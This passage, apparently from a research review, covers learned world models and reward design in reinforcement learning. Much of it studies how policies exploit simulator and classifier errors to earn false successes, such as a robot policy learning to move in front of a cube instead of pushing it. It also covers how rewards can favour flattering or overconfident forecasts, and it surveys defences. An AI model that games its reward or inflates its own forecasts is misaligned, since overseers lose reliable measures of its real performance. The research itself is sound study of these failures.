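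Xu and colleagues did not choose these movements for their high values, so plan selection cannot explain the result. The training data is a more likely cause. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, often with only one series of movements from each starting position. A model can fit such data well without learning what would have happened if the robot had moved differently. In the theory of data selection, forecasts tend to end up too low because an agent abandons plans that look bad, but here they end up too high because people chose the data and kept the successes.

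A learned simulator can overestimate success most for the weakest policies. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted and true success rates for four policies on simulated two-armed tasks. The baseline model's predictions followed the line 0.919x + 0.087, where x is the true success rate. On that line, a true rate of 10% gives a prediction of about 18%, while a true rate of 90% gives about 91%.

Learned simulators can also underestimate a policy. *PrimeSim* (2026) evaluated eight policies in LIBERO and in two learned simulators. One simulator, a video generator fine-tuned on the same tasks, underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. The other, which had also learned from about 30,000 hours of robot recordings, was off by 2.8 points on average and ranked all eight policies correctly.

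### What policy training adds

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a policy trains on generated videos. Its world model produces video in short chunks, each based on the first frame of the attempt, the last few generated frames and the next movements. Because each chunk builds on the model's own output, a small early mistake carries over into all later chunks. On held-out recordings, a standard measure of visual error rose from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.091 over 512. Eventually, the video may show an object in the gripper when the real gripper would have missed it, and the classifier then classifies the attempt as a success.

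Long attempts also give the classifier more chances to be wrong, because an attempt counts as successful as soon as the classifier labels one generated frame a success. If each frame of a failed attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of being mislabelled, a 200-frame attempt would have an 18% chance of receiving a false reward. Errors in neighbouring frames usually occur together, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still grow with the length of the attempt.

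The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), can then amplify a false success. It runs a group of attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one of eight attempts earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.125. The rewarded attempt is 0.875 above the average and each of the others is 0.125 below it, so it affects the policy seven times as strongly as any one of them. If that success was false, the policy learns the movements that produced the error.

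As the policy changes, its behaviour differs more and more from the model's training data, so the model's predictions become less reliable. Jiang and colleagues found that the policy's success rate in the model could keep rising while its success rate in LIBERO lagged behind.

Jiang and colleagues used two remedies. First, they started some imagined attempts from key frames, which are recorded images from just before the point where the policy usually fails. If a robot tends to fumble its grasp, for example, the model then has to predict only the grasp, not the whole approach. Second, they updated the model along with the policy. They fitted the model to 1,500 attempts by the original policy and trained the policy inside it. They then recorded 1,000 attempts by the improved policy in LIBERO, refitted the model, and resumed training.

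The table gives success rates in LIBERO, in percent, for two sets of ten tasks. The original policy had learned from very few demonstrations.

| Version | Spatial tasks | Object tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no imagined training | 63.6 | 36.4 | 50.0 |
| Key frames, model fitted to 1,500 attempts by the original policy | 75.4 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| Key frames, model fitted to 2,500 attempts by the original policy | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.5 |
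| Updated model, no key frames | 81.6 | 77.8 | 79.7 |
| Updated model and key frames | 84.2 | 80.8 | 82.5 |

When both versions used 2,500 recorded attempts, updating the model raised the average by 5 points. Adding 1,000 more attempts by the original policy raised it by only 1.7, so it matters which policy supplies the data. Key frames added 2.8 points. Even without an update, imagined training raised the average by almost 26 points, so a flawed simulator can still be useful for training. No version left out both the update and the key frames, so their combined effect is unknown.

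Across all four sets of LIBERO tasks, the full method raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5%. Reinforcement learning directly in LIBERO, with the same 2,500 attempts per set, reached 44.6%. Developers accept the risk of false successes because of this difference in performance.

The gains carried over to physical robots. Over three tasks with 30 attempts each, the success rate rose from 51% to 80% on a Franka arm and from 16% to 29% on a less precise AgileX Piper arm. WMPO, an earlier method that also trains policies in a learned video simulator, reached 64% on the Franka and 19% on the Piper. On LIBERO's longest tasks, WMPO left the success rate at 13.8%, while WoVR raised it to 35.8%. This result fits the idea that errors build up over time, but WoVR also has a more accurate video model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the remedies.

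### A policy that exploited its simulator

In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop with a physical arm that had to place a cup on a plate and push a cube into a dustpan. They were mainly concerned with near misses, where the gripper is slightly out of position but the video model shows a success anyway. So they trained their model on near misses as well as successes, and had it predict the reward along with the video. On three test sets, the model's videos showed the correct outcome at least 90% of the time. Without the near misses, this fell to between 54% and 66%.

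In the first round of training, the cube policy learned to move in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly, because the world model did not capture the spatial details of that movement. Liu and colleagues recorded the policy's real attempts, refitted the model, and trained the policy again from its original starting point. It then pushed more precisely.

The original policies succeeded in 4 of 30 real attempts with the cup and 8 of 30 with the cube. Successes rose to 11 and 12 after the first round, and to 15 and 16 after the second. The overall improvement is too large to plausibly be luck, but the improvement from the first round to the second could be. The policy that exploited the model still did somewhat better in reality than the original, so exploitation can limit a policy's progress without making the policy worse.

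A developer who watched only the simulated scores could easily miss this. For the physical tasks, Liu and colleagues plotted success rates during training from attempts inside the world model, and took the final figures from attempts on the robot.

Across eight tasks, the model's predicted reward matched the true outcome 87% of the time. The harm from the remaining errors depends on how often the policy succeeds. Suppose a policy succeeds in 13% of attempts, as the original cup policy did, and the model rewards every success along with 10% of failures. About 40% of the rewarded attempts would then be failures. If the policy succeeded 90% of the time, that share would fall to about 1%. Rewarding failures by mistake is therefore most dangerous early in training, when the policy is weak.

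### Whether the world model learned to flatter

A policy can score high in the model and low in reality even if reward never taught the model to make flattering predictions. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *WoVR+*, a follow-up to WoVR, that the developers freeze the world model during each phase of policy training. The model's response to any given movements therefore stays the same, so a widening gap between the two scores must come from the policy shifting toward movements that the model or the classifier overrates. When the developers train the model, they fit it to recorded video.

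World-VLA-Loop trains its video model on reward data, but the target is the recorded reward, so this training discourages predictions that overstate how well the robot performs.

The classifier can also mislabel a video even when the video is accurate. Liu and colleagues used a general-purpose vision-language model to classify whether the robot had succeeded in their generated videos. On one task it was right 58% of the time, compared with 90% for their own reward predictor. A policy trained on labels from such a classifier could exploit its errors even if the world model were perfect.

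A developer could isolate the effect of plan selection by comparing how much the model overestimates policies trained elsewhere with how much it overestimates a policy trained inside it. If the overestimate is 3 points for the policies trained elsewhere and 20 for the one trained inside the model, most of the 20 points come from selection. The reward would no longer be separate from the world model if developers added successful imagined videos to the model's training data, because the model would then be trained to imitate the false successes among them.

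### Cases where imagined training or prediction worked

Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent described earlier, could not correct its world model by playing the game. Hafner and colleagues found that it still did much better than an earlier OpenAI agent trained offline, while using 100 times less data. It also beat agents that only copied recorded players, so practising in the model helped it in the real game. Because these results only compare how well agents play, they do not show how close the predicted returns were to the actual ones.

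*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) compares predicted and actual returns for an agent that has to swing a two-jointed pendulum upright. At each step, the agent's policy and world model generate five possible sequences of actions, each 15 steps long. The planner improves each sequence slightly, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again from the next observation. The predicted and actual returns differed little across three training runs, each tested for ten episodes.

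Spieler and Behnke suggest that the short horizon and constant replanning explain this. Errors have little time to build up over a 15-step prediction, and the agent takes only one action before it gets a real observation and replans. The light search may also have helped, because the optimizer's curse is weaker when a planner compares fewer plans. Their planner evaluates the model 75 times per step, compared with 120,000 times for two older planners they tested.

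This is limited evidence against model exploitation. It covers one task, and the agent averaged only 147 out of a possible 1,000, so it does not show that forecasts stay accurate for a skilled agent. On a harder task, making a simulated dog run, Spieler and Behnke found that another planning agent, TD-MPC2, overestimated its returns early in training and underestimated them at the end.

Some robot simulators predict the success rates of fixed policies well. Zhou and colleagues tested two policies on each of three tasks, with 120 attempts in the model and 120 on the robot for each pair. The correlation between the two success rates was 0.97. *PlayWorld* (2026), which trained its model on a robot's autonomous play, found a correlation of 0.88 across a range of policies. A high correlation does not rule out a constant bias, because a model that added ten percentage points to every real success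 rate would have a correlation of 1.

*WorldFailBench* (2026) found that models that predicted a policy's success rate well could still be wrong about how or when the policy would fail. Generated videos also often understated how much a change in the scene would affect success, so a policy might appear more robust than it is.

### Evidence for the main defences

A common defence is to train several models or value predictors on the same task, called an ensemble, and penalise plans on which they disagree. Disagreement tends to be high where data is scarce. Spieler and Behnke use five value predictors, multiply the average of their predictions by their standard deviation, and subtract 1% of the result from the plan's score at each step.

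On the running task, episodes with more disagreement had lower returns, with rank correlations between −0.80 and −0.93 depending on the planner. Disagreement correlated less strongly with the actual error in the value predictions, at 0.46 to 0.68. Removing the penalty lowered the pendulum score only from 596 to 583 in a stronger version of the agent, well within the variation between runs. On a button-pressing task, the agent succeeded 67% of the time with the penalty and 100% without it. Spieler and Behnke attribute the penalty's small benefit to the agent's already small value errors. Disagreement can also miss errors, since networks trained only on successful demonstrations may all wrongly predict success.

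Pessimistic methods lower the predicted rewards or values of plans that the data supports poorly. Wang and colleagues name MOPO and COMBO as examples for agents that learn from fixed recordings. Lower forecasts are useful only if the model can still tell good plans from bad ones. On one set of long tasks, Xu and colleagues found a model that gave high values to only 2.5% of failures, but it also gave low values to more than 99% of successes. Anyone who checked only for optimism would have rated it highly. Xu and colleagues did not test MOPO or COMBO, so their result is a warning about how to measure pessimism, not evidence against those methods.

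There is more direct evidence for shortening imagined attempts, including the gain from key frames in WoVR. Zhou and colleagues trained a robot to package a phone by dividing the task into four stages. Each imagined attempt began from a recorded image at the start of a stage and earned a reward for completing that stage. Success on the full task rose from 30% to 75%, though part of the gain may come from other changes to the model and training. The theory of exploitability gives a reason to expect some benefit, because the accuracy a model needs rises steeply with the planning horizon. But a short attempt can end before a mistake has consequences. For example, the robot may finish one stage with a loose grip and drop the phone in the next.

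It also helps to keep the policy's movements close to those the model has seen. During training, developers add random noise so that the policy tries new movements. When Zhou and colleagues added independent noise at every moment, the jitter made the model's predictions worse, and success on a task with a bottle fell from 79% to 77% after 50 updates. When they kept the noise constant within each short series of movements, success rose to 93%.

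Fresh real data addresses the errors that a policy is currently exploiting, and both WoVR and World-VLA-Loop improved after collecting it. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) combines fresh real data with a filter that discards imagined attempts if they show too little progress or if their video does not match the robot's movements. The policy is trained on the rest.

The kind of real data used for fine-tuning also matters. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned one model on their altered demonstrations and another on the same number of failures by a current policy. The average difference between the values of successes and failures was 0.124 with the altered demonstrations and 0.014 with the policy's failures. Altered demonstrations start from the same situation as a known success, so they show the model how different movements change the outcome. After training on them, the share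 of failures with high values fell from 80% to between 30% and 43% across four runs. In tests with a physical arm, the predicted video looked like a success for 10 of 30 failures, down from 27 of 30.

This is compatible with WoVR's finding that data from the current policy is valuable, because Jiang and colleagues measured how much a policy improved, while Xu and colleagues measured how well a model distinguished success from failure. The altered demonstrations also had a drawback in the LIBERO tests, where the share of real successes that the model labelled as failures rose from 31% to 38%.

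## Experiments with world models trained for reward or value

The robot developers in the last section fitted their world models to recordings and used reward to change only the policy. Other researchers also use reward or value to train the world model, some to make it optimistic and others to focus its limited capacity on whatever affects the return.

### Adding optimism to Dreamer

Mete and colleagues trained DreamerV3's world model partly to imagine good outcomes. They did the same with STORM, a similar agent whose world model is a transformer, the kind of network used in most language models.

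They adapted the extra loss from the way these agents train their policies. The agent imagines a trajectory, and for each step the training code computes the advantage, A, which is the amount by which the imagined return beat the critic's estimate. A policy-gradient loss is −Σ A · log π(a|s). Lowering it makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. Mete and colleagues replaced the probability of the action with the model's probability of the next state, and added a second term:

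loss = −α · Σ A · log p(s′|s,a) − η · Σ H(p)

Lowering this loss makes the model more likely to generate next states whose value exceeds the critic's estimate. In the two-plan example, an accurate model gives the large payoff of 10 a probability q of 0.1, and the critic estimates the risky plan's return at 1.9. If the model samples the payoff of 10, the advantage is 8.1, and training raises q. If it samples the payoff of 1, the advantage is −0.9, and training makes that payoff less likely, which also raises q.

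The weight α sets the strength of the optimism. DreamerV3 divides each advantage by the typical range of returns, so the same α can work for games with very different scores. In the second term, H(p) is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many next states. This term discourages the model from putting all its probability on a single good outcome. It pulls q toward one half, so it doesn't measure accuracy either.

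The usual accuracy losses stay switched on, and α is only 0.0001. Such a small weight can still matter because the accuracy loss averages over all recorded steps, so it has little force where the record is thin. Suppose the advantages are divided by 9, the range of returns in the example, and the model imagines one try of the risky plan for every recorded step. Leaving out the entropy term, q settles where

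f · (q − 0.1) = α · q(1 − q)

Here f is the share of recorded steps in which the agent tries the risky plan. If f is 1, q rises only to 0.10001. If f is one in 10,000, q rises to 0.32, which is above 0.22, so the agent tries the risky plan.

In the theory of reward-biased likelihood, the weight on reward has to decrease as data accumulates. Mete and colleagues kept this weight, α, constant in their main experiments and acknowledge that this is probably too simple to get the most out of exploration.

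### Where optimism improved play

The main test was Atari100K, a set of 26 games in which the agent gets the equivalent of about two hours of play per game. Scores are normalised so that random play is 0% and a human tester's score is 100%. The optimistic DreamerV3 averaged 152.68%, compared with 97.45% for the original.

Two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 54 of those 55 points. In Krull, the mean score doubled from 8,320 to 16,816, but the median fell from 8,955 to 7,215, so a few exceptional results produced the gain. The gain in Up N Down is more reliable, since the median rose from 14,185 to 51,325. Across all 26 games, the optimistic agent had the higher mean in 14 and the lower mean in 11, and both versions scored zero in Freeway. Optimism raised STORM's average from 75.90% to 80.68%, improving scores in 14 games and lowering them in 12.

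Optimism should help most when rewards are rare, because an agent that has never seen a reward has little reason to try anything in particular. The table gives results for tasks with rare rewards. The agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum in the acrobot task and a pole on a cart in the cartpole task.

| Task | Agent | Mean, original | Mean, optimistic | Median, original | Median, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
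| Private Eye | DreamerV3 | 894 | 1,676 | 100 | 100 |
| Private Eye | STORM | 116 | 2,120 | 100 | 100 |
| Freeway | STORM | 0 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Acrobot, from state readings | DreamerV3 | 8.4 | 34.6 | 1.5 | 28 |
| Acrobot, from images | DreamerV3 | 14.2 | 38.6 | 0 | 36 |
| Cartpole, from state readings | DreamerV3 | 664 | 747 | 762 | 784 |
| Cartpole, from images | DreamerV3 | 752 | 796 | 757 | 791 |

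The acrobot results are the clearest because the median rose along with the mean, though the scores are still very low. In Private Eye and Freeway, optimism led to occasional successes but did not change the median. Human testers average 69,571 in Private Eye, far more than even the improved agents scored. With much longer training, the optimistic DreamerV3 earned nearly twice the original's mean return in Private Eye. In Montezuma's Revenge, another game with rare rewards, it matched the original's score with less experience. The two versions performed about equally on most of the other control tasks.

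Performance depends heavily on the amount of optimism. On the cartpole task with rare rewards, the agent did badly when α was 0.1, a thousand times the usual value. It learned nothing when η, the weight on entropy, was 0.03, and it did worse than usual without the entropy term.

Mete and colleagues report scores but not forecast errors, so their experiments show that a little optimism can improve play, but not how much it raised the predicted returns or whether the forecasts became accurate again as data accumulated.

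### Optimistic dynamics in small worlds

Eysenbach and colleagues examined what a reward-biased model learns. In their method, the model is rewarded for predicting high returns, and the agent is penalised for relying on transitions that a classifier can distinguish from real ones. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid with a reward at one goal. Random noise sometimes moved the agent to a neighbouring square, with every direction equally likely.

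The learned model predicted that the noise tended to push the agent toward the goal. The agent nevertheless learned to reach the goal in the real grid faster than Q-learning, a standard method, did with a perfect model. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute this to the learned model's optimism. If the imagined noise often carries the agent to the goal, the agent imagines the reward sooner and can start learning which moves lead there.

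In a second grid, the model could make only one prediction for each block of 3 by 3 squares, which was too coarse to represent the walls. The classifier detected that the model was unreliable near walls, and the resulting penalty steered the agent around them. Without the penalty, the agent tried to go through a wall and never reached the goal.

They also tested the logarithm of reward, which their objective uses and VMBPO's leaves out. In a world with three states, the state on the right gave slightly more reward than the one on the left, but wind blew the agent out of it half the time. Going left was therefore better, and the agent trained with the logarithm did so. VMBPO went right and earned lower, more variable returns. On the first grid, the objective with the logarithm never exceeded the log of the true expected return, while VMBPO's objective overestimated the return. Both results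 match the theory, in which leaving out the logarithm makes the agent favour variance.

When Eysenbach and colleagues reused the optimistic model for other tasks in the grid, it sped up learning on difficult tasks similar to the original and did not slow learning on dissimilar ones, although reusing a biased model could cause problems.

The experiments on simulated robots used the version of the method without the penalty, and the model learned biases that are easy to see. In a task where a robot arm has to push a puck, the model predicted that the puck would slide toward the arm before the arm touched it. A running robot that had tripped was more likely to stay upright in the model than in the simulator. Both simulators are deterministic, so reward could bias the model only because the network had limited capacity.

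The optimistic method's policies still outperformed those of the 2019 method of Janner and co-authors, which fits its model only for accuracy, on four manipulation tasks. On a drawer-opening task, the optimistic method's value estimates were also more accurate. The older method's estimates became very large, probably because its policy was exploiting errors in its model. So a model biased by reward can forecast better than one trained only for accuracy, if selecting plans distorts the second model's forecasts more. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward, because the optimistic method also trained its model to fool a classifier, which may have made its predictions more realistic.

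### Predicting value instead of the world

A world model can also learn to predict value correctly without learning much else. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) call a model properly value equivalent for a set of policies if, under each policy, every state has the same expected return in the model as in the real environment. In the two-plan example, a model in which the risky plan always returns 1.9 meets this definition and ranks the plans correctly, even though no real try returns 1.9.

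Such a model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the return, such as the background of an image. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model is value equivalent for every deterministic policy, the best policy in the model is also best in the real environment. The guarantee fails if even one deterministic policy is left out, because that policy might be the only optimal one and the model might undervalue it.

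MuZero is the best-known agent with a model of this kind. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, designed it to plan without knowing the rules of a game. It converts what it observes into an internal state and predicts how each possible move would change that state. Nothing in the training requires the internal state to resemble the board or the screen. From each internal state, the network predicts the reward, the value and the move that a search would choose. For each recorded position, the loss adds up the errors in these predictions over the position itself and five imagined moves:

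loss = Σ (reward error + value error + move error) + a penalty on large parameters

The target for the reward is the reward the agent received in the game. In board games, the target for the value is the final result. In Atari games, it combines n steps of real rewards with the agent's own estimate, ν, of what follows:

u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν

The agent gets the value estimate ν by searching with the model it is training, so an overestimate can feed back into the target. With γ at 0.99 and n at 10, an estimate that is 5 too high makes the target 4.5 too high. If the network learns this target exactly and the process repeats, the error shrinks by about 10% each time, because every new target contains ten real rewards. After 23 rounds, the error is below 0.5.

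Although value shapes MuZero's model, the training doesn't favour high values. If the target is 5, the loss is the same for a prediction of 10 as for a prediction of 0. By contrast, Mete and colleagues' loss falls when the imagined outcome gets better, whether or not that outcome is realistic.

Schrittwieser and colleagues report that MuZero matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, an earlier program that knew the rules, in Go, chess and shogi. In Go, it played as well as a search using a perfect model, even when it searched for ten seconds per move instead of the tenth of a second it had in training. In Atari games, its scores stopped improving at about 100 simulated sequences per move, which Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest may be due to errors in the model.

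### How accurate MuZero's model is

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured those errors. The researchers trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, Cart Pole and a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the real environment gave.

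The predictions were very accurate for short sequences of the agent's own actions, but the error grew with length, so the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had gathered its data. The error was larger still for other behaviour. When He and colleagues ranked every possible sequence of four or eight actions by how likely the agent was to choose it, the unlikely sequences had the largest errors.

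They also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. A planner that relies on such a model may therefore fail to identify a good policy.

MuZero's search normally concentrates on moves to which its policy network assigns high probability. To test how much this matters for planning, He and colleagues made the search treat all moves alike and estimate what followed by playing random moves in the model. Planning then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search with a perfect model. The policy network had guided the search toward familiar moves, where the model's errors were smaller. This guidance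 therefore protects against model exploitation, much like keeping a robot's movements close to those in the training data.

He and colleagues measured the absolute size of these errors, so their results don't show whether the model's predictions were too high or too low. The failed searches show that the model ranked some actions in the wrong order, but this could be because it overrated a bad action or because it underrated a better one.

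### A bias toward the middle

*λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023) identifies a different problem with MuZero's loss. It proves that in an environment with randomness, the loss can teach an agent the wrong values even if its world model is perfect.

The problem comes from comparing an outcome sampled from the model with a recorded one. Suppose the model correctly gives the large payoff a chance of 0.1. For each recorded try of the risky plan, the training code samples an outcome from the model and moves its value toward the recorded payoff. The two outcomes are independent, so a sampled large payoff is usually paired with a recorded payoff of 1. The recorded payoff averages 1.9 whichever outcome is sampled, so the loss is lowest when the large and small payoffs are both given a value of 1.9.

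The forecast for the risky plan as a whole is still correct, but the agent overrates the bad outcome and underrates the good one. This matters if it has a choice to make afterwards. If it could exchange its payoff for a certain 1.5, it should do so after the small payoff, but it never would because it values both outcomes at 1.9.

A follow-up, *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025), showed that a related bias affects the model's probabilities. If a model draws its outcomes at random, the average loss equals the squared error of its average forecast plus the variance of the sampled values. Training can lower the loss by reducing that variance, even if the average forecast gets worse. If the values of the two outcomes stay at 10 and 1, the loss for the risky plan is lowest when q is 0, which makes the forecast 1 instead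 of the correct 1.9. If the true chance of the large payoff were 0.9, the loss would be lowest when q is 1, and the forecast would be 10 instead of 9.1.

This bias makes a plan that usually goes well look better than it is and one that usually goes badly look worse, so it has no general tendency to raise forecasts. Voelcker and colleagues correct it by drawing several outcomes from the model, estimating their variance, and subtracting that variance from the loss. On a thousand small random problems, the corrected loss generally gave the most accurate values, except where the environment was nearly deterministic. It also clearly improved control of a simulated humanoid but made less difference for a simulated dog.

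The follow-up also narrows the earlier claim about MuZero, because the bias depends on randomness in the model, not in the environment. MuZero's original model predicts a single next state for each action. It can represent the result of the risky plan as one state worth 1.9, and its loss is then not biased in this way. In the 2023 experiments, Voelcker and colleagues found that an agent with a MuZero-style loss lost its advantage over a simpler agent when they added strong noise to a humanoid's movements. That agent's model also seems to have predicted a single next state, so something other than this bias may have caused the drop.

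### Mistaking luck for skill

Some agents learn to act by predicting what a successful agent would do. The Decision Transformer, for example, learns from recorded trajectories to predict each next action, given the current situation and the return that the trajectory went on to earn. To use it, a developer enters a high return and lets the agent take the actions it predicts.

The network can make the same mistake as an agent that conditions on success, even without an explicit world model. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates this with a gambling task that has three actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time and a large loss otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The third is also a gamble with a poor average. If the recorded player chose at random, a third of the trajectories that earned exactly 1 used the second action.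 An agent conditioned on a return of 1 will therefore take that action a third of the time and average −0.17.

More data of the same kind doesn't help, because selecting the trajectories that earned a reward of 1 removes the gambles that lost. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million recorded frames than with 5% of them.

Paster and colleagues prove that an agent of this type can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that a trajectory reached it gives no extra information about how the environment behaved. Returns usually don't meet this condition, because a high return is evidence of good luck. Their method, ESPER, groups trajectories so that the groups reveal as little as possible about luck. It trains the grouping to describe the player's actions without helping another network predict the environment's next state. It then labels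 each trajectory with the average return of its group. In the gambling task, a group could contain all trajectories with the same action, so the label for a gamble would average the wins and losses.

Paster and colleagues scaled each task so that the best possible average return was 1. ESPER earned 1.0 in the gambling task and 0.81 in 2048, compared with −0.02 and 0.57 for the Decision Transformer. A standard method that learns cautious value estimates earned 1.0 and 0.70 on the same tasks. In Connect Four against a partly random opponent, ESPER earned 0.99. The paper gives two figures for the Decision Transformer in that game, 0.8 and 0.2. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment to separate luck from skill, and its training can be sensitive to the settings.

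### If no real trials follow

Mete and colleagues' agents benefited from deliberate optimism because they kept playing the real games. Suppose that in the earlier calculation, where q rose to 0.32, the record holds 100,000 steps, including ten tries of the risky plan. The optimistic agent starts choosing that plan. If the new tries succeed as often as the old ones did, about five of them bring q below 0.22, and the agent returns to the safe plan. It has lost about 1.1 per try, or 5.5 in total. If the risky plan had been better, the agent would have discovered that with the same small loss.

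Suppose the developer trains the agent on the fixed record and then deploys it without further training. The agent takes the risky plan every time and loses an average of 1.1 per attempt. Because it is optimistic, it acts in the part of the world where the record has the least data, and no new data reduces q.

Experience with the penalty for unrealistic predictions supports the same conclusion. The penalty hurt the performance of Eysenbach and colleagues' simulated robots, which were still gathering data, but they note that earlier researchers found similar penalties critical for agents that learn only from fixed recordings. Neither they nor Mete and colleagues trained an optimistic model on fixed recordings alone, so the amount of harm it would do there remains unmeasured.

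Real trials also correct a bias only if the training uses the failures. An optimistic DreamerV3 fits its model to every recorded outcome, so each failure lowers q. In the two-plan example, a Decision Transformer conditioned on a return of 10 will always choose the risky plan, because no other plan has ever returned 10. If it is retrained on its new results, nine in ten of them will carry the label 1, and those won't affect its choice when it is conditioned on 10 again.

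## Experiments with language models rewarded for their predictions or their confidence

In most of the robot and game experiments, the developer could decide which network the reward would adjust. That is harder with an agent built on a language model, because the same network often chooses the actions, predicts their results and supplies part of its own reward. Developers have tried three kinds of reward, which differ in how much they depend on what really happens.

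| What earns the reward | What ties it to reality | What could raise it without better knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A predicted observation that matches the real one | The recorded observation | Vague predictions, or actions with predictable results |
| An accurate stated chance of success | Whether the attempt succeeded | Plans whose result is certain, including certain failures |
| The model's own confidence, or agreement among its answers | Only the tendency of confident or common answers to be right | More confidence, or the same answer every time |

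An overly favorable forecast lowers the first two rewards but can raise the last. A model's confidence in an answer is a forecast that the answer is right, and nothing outside the model checks that forecast.

### Rewards for predicting the next observation

Developers reward accurate predictions in the hope that an agent that knows what its actions do will choose better ones. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this explains why such rewards improve agents' performance in ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in a garbage can.

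The training used 20,000 recorded steps. For each one, a 7-billion-parameter language model read the history and the action, reasoned about the effect, and wrote the observation it expected next. The model was rewarded for its predictions, not for choosing good actions. A prediction earned a reward of 1 if a second model rated its meaning close enough to a target observation, and 0 otherwise.

Che and colleagues compared four versions of the model. The first trained on the true next observations, and the second trained on real observations from other steps, so its targets were realistic but wrong. For the third, a coin flip decided each reward, and the fourth had no extra training. A separate language model then judged 1,200 new predictions from each version, and each version played every task 64 times. The game listed the possible actions at each step in one form of the test, while the agent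 had to write its own commands in the other.

| Training | Prediction accuracy | Success per attempt, actions listed | Tasks solved in 64 attempts, actions listed | Success per attempt, no list | Tasks solved in 64 attempts, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75 | 11.48 | 56.20 | 0.02 | 1.09 |
| True targets | 57.00 | 37.30 | 83.94 | 8.95 | 52.92 |
| Mismatched targets | 27.25 | 34.55 | 83.21 | 14.52 | 70.80 |
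| Random rewards | 52.75 | 30.41 | 87.23 | 14.34 | 74.09 |

When the actions were listed, training on true observations raised success per attempt by 25.8 points. Training on wrong observations raised it by 23.1 points, even though it made the model's predictions much worse than they were before training. Training on coin flips raised it by 18.9 points. Using true observations instead of wrong ones therefore added only 2.7 points. When the actions were not listed, the model trained on true observations did worst of the three trained versions.

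Much of the improvement may have come from learning to use the game's commands. The game carried out no action in 63% of the untrained agent's steps, for example because it could not parse the command. This share fell to 14–20% in the trained versions, which also spent far less time repeating the same moves.

Che and colleagues then shuffled the rewards from the mismatched training among the eight predictions for each step, so that a reward no longer depended on the prediction that received it. This training no longer taught the model wrong observations, and prediction accuracy rose from 27% to 50%. Success per attempt fell slightly, from 34.6% to 31.7%.

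In one game, the agent trained on mismatched targets was holding an apple in front of an open microwave. It predicted that heating the apple there would not work, considered the stove, and then used the microwave anyway. The apple heated up, and the agent finished the task.

These results suggest that better task performance does not ensure truthful forecasts, though this inference goes slightly beyond the question the audit addressed. Even if an agent succeeds three times as often after prediction training, a developer cannot conclude that its predictions have improved. However, the audit does not show that this kind of reward makes forecasts flattering, because the mismatched targets were wrong at random rather than favorable.

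The evidence on acting comes mainly from ALFWorld. Che and colleagues repeated the test on ScienceWorld, a text game with elementary science tasks. Mismatched targets gave an accuracy of 10% there, and true targets gave 72%, but every version succeeded in fewer than 2% of its attempts, too few to show much about acting. Accurate predictions can also make later training more effective. Che and colleagues cite an experiment by Gupta and co-authors with Rubik's cubes, in which models that represented the cube's state more accurately gained more from later reinforcement learning.

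### Predicting a score before seeing it

Some developers reward the prediction and the action together. Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, had a language model design molecules with a desired mix of chemical properties. The same network proposes a molecule and predicts its properties. An evaluation program then calculates the actual values, and the proposal earns

(1 − α) · score + α · (1 − prediction error)

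where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on accuracy. Inflating the prediction cannot raise the score, and it increases the error, so this reward discourages flattering predictions. It does favor molecules that are easy to predict. Suppose one molecule scores 0.8 with a prediction error of 0.4, and another scores 0.7 with an error of 0.1. The worse molecule earns more once α is above 0.25.

The ablations switched prediction on or off to see what it contributes. Before any reinforcement learning, an agent with chemistry tools found molecules with an average best score of 4.07 without predictions and 4.33 with them. The full system, which used reinforcement learning, reached 4.39, but this further gain is well within the variation between runs. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the model write down a prediction rather than from rewarding accurate ones.

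The prediction errors also fell as the search went on. The model may have learned more about how molecules behave, or the search may have moved toward molecules similar to those already evaluated. A developer could tell these explanations apart by testing successive versions of the model on one fixed set of molecules.

### A stated chance of success that also trains the policy

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine and to solve math problems. At each step, the model first writes an imagined plan, a few keywords, and its confidence q that the plan will succeed, then reasons and acts.

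Once the attempt ends, I is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and the forecast earns

I − (q − I)²

The squared term alone would favor predictable outcomes, even predictable failures, as in the earlier example of the manager and the expert. Adding I corrects this. If the plan's true chance of success is p, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)², which is highest, at p², when the forecast is honest (q = p). In that example, with honest forecasts, the expected reward is 0.36 for the option with a 0.6 chance of success and 0.04 for the one with a 0.2 chance.

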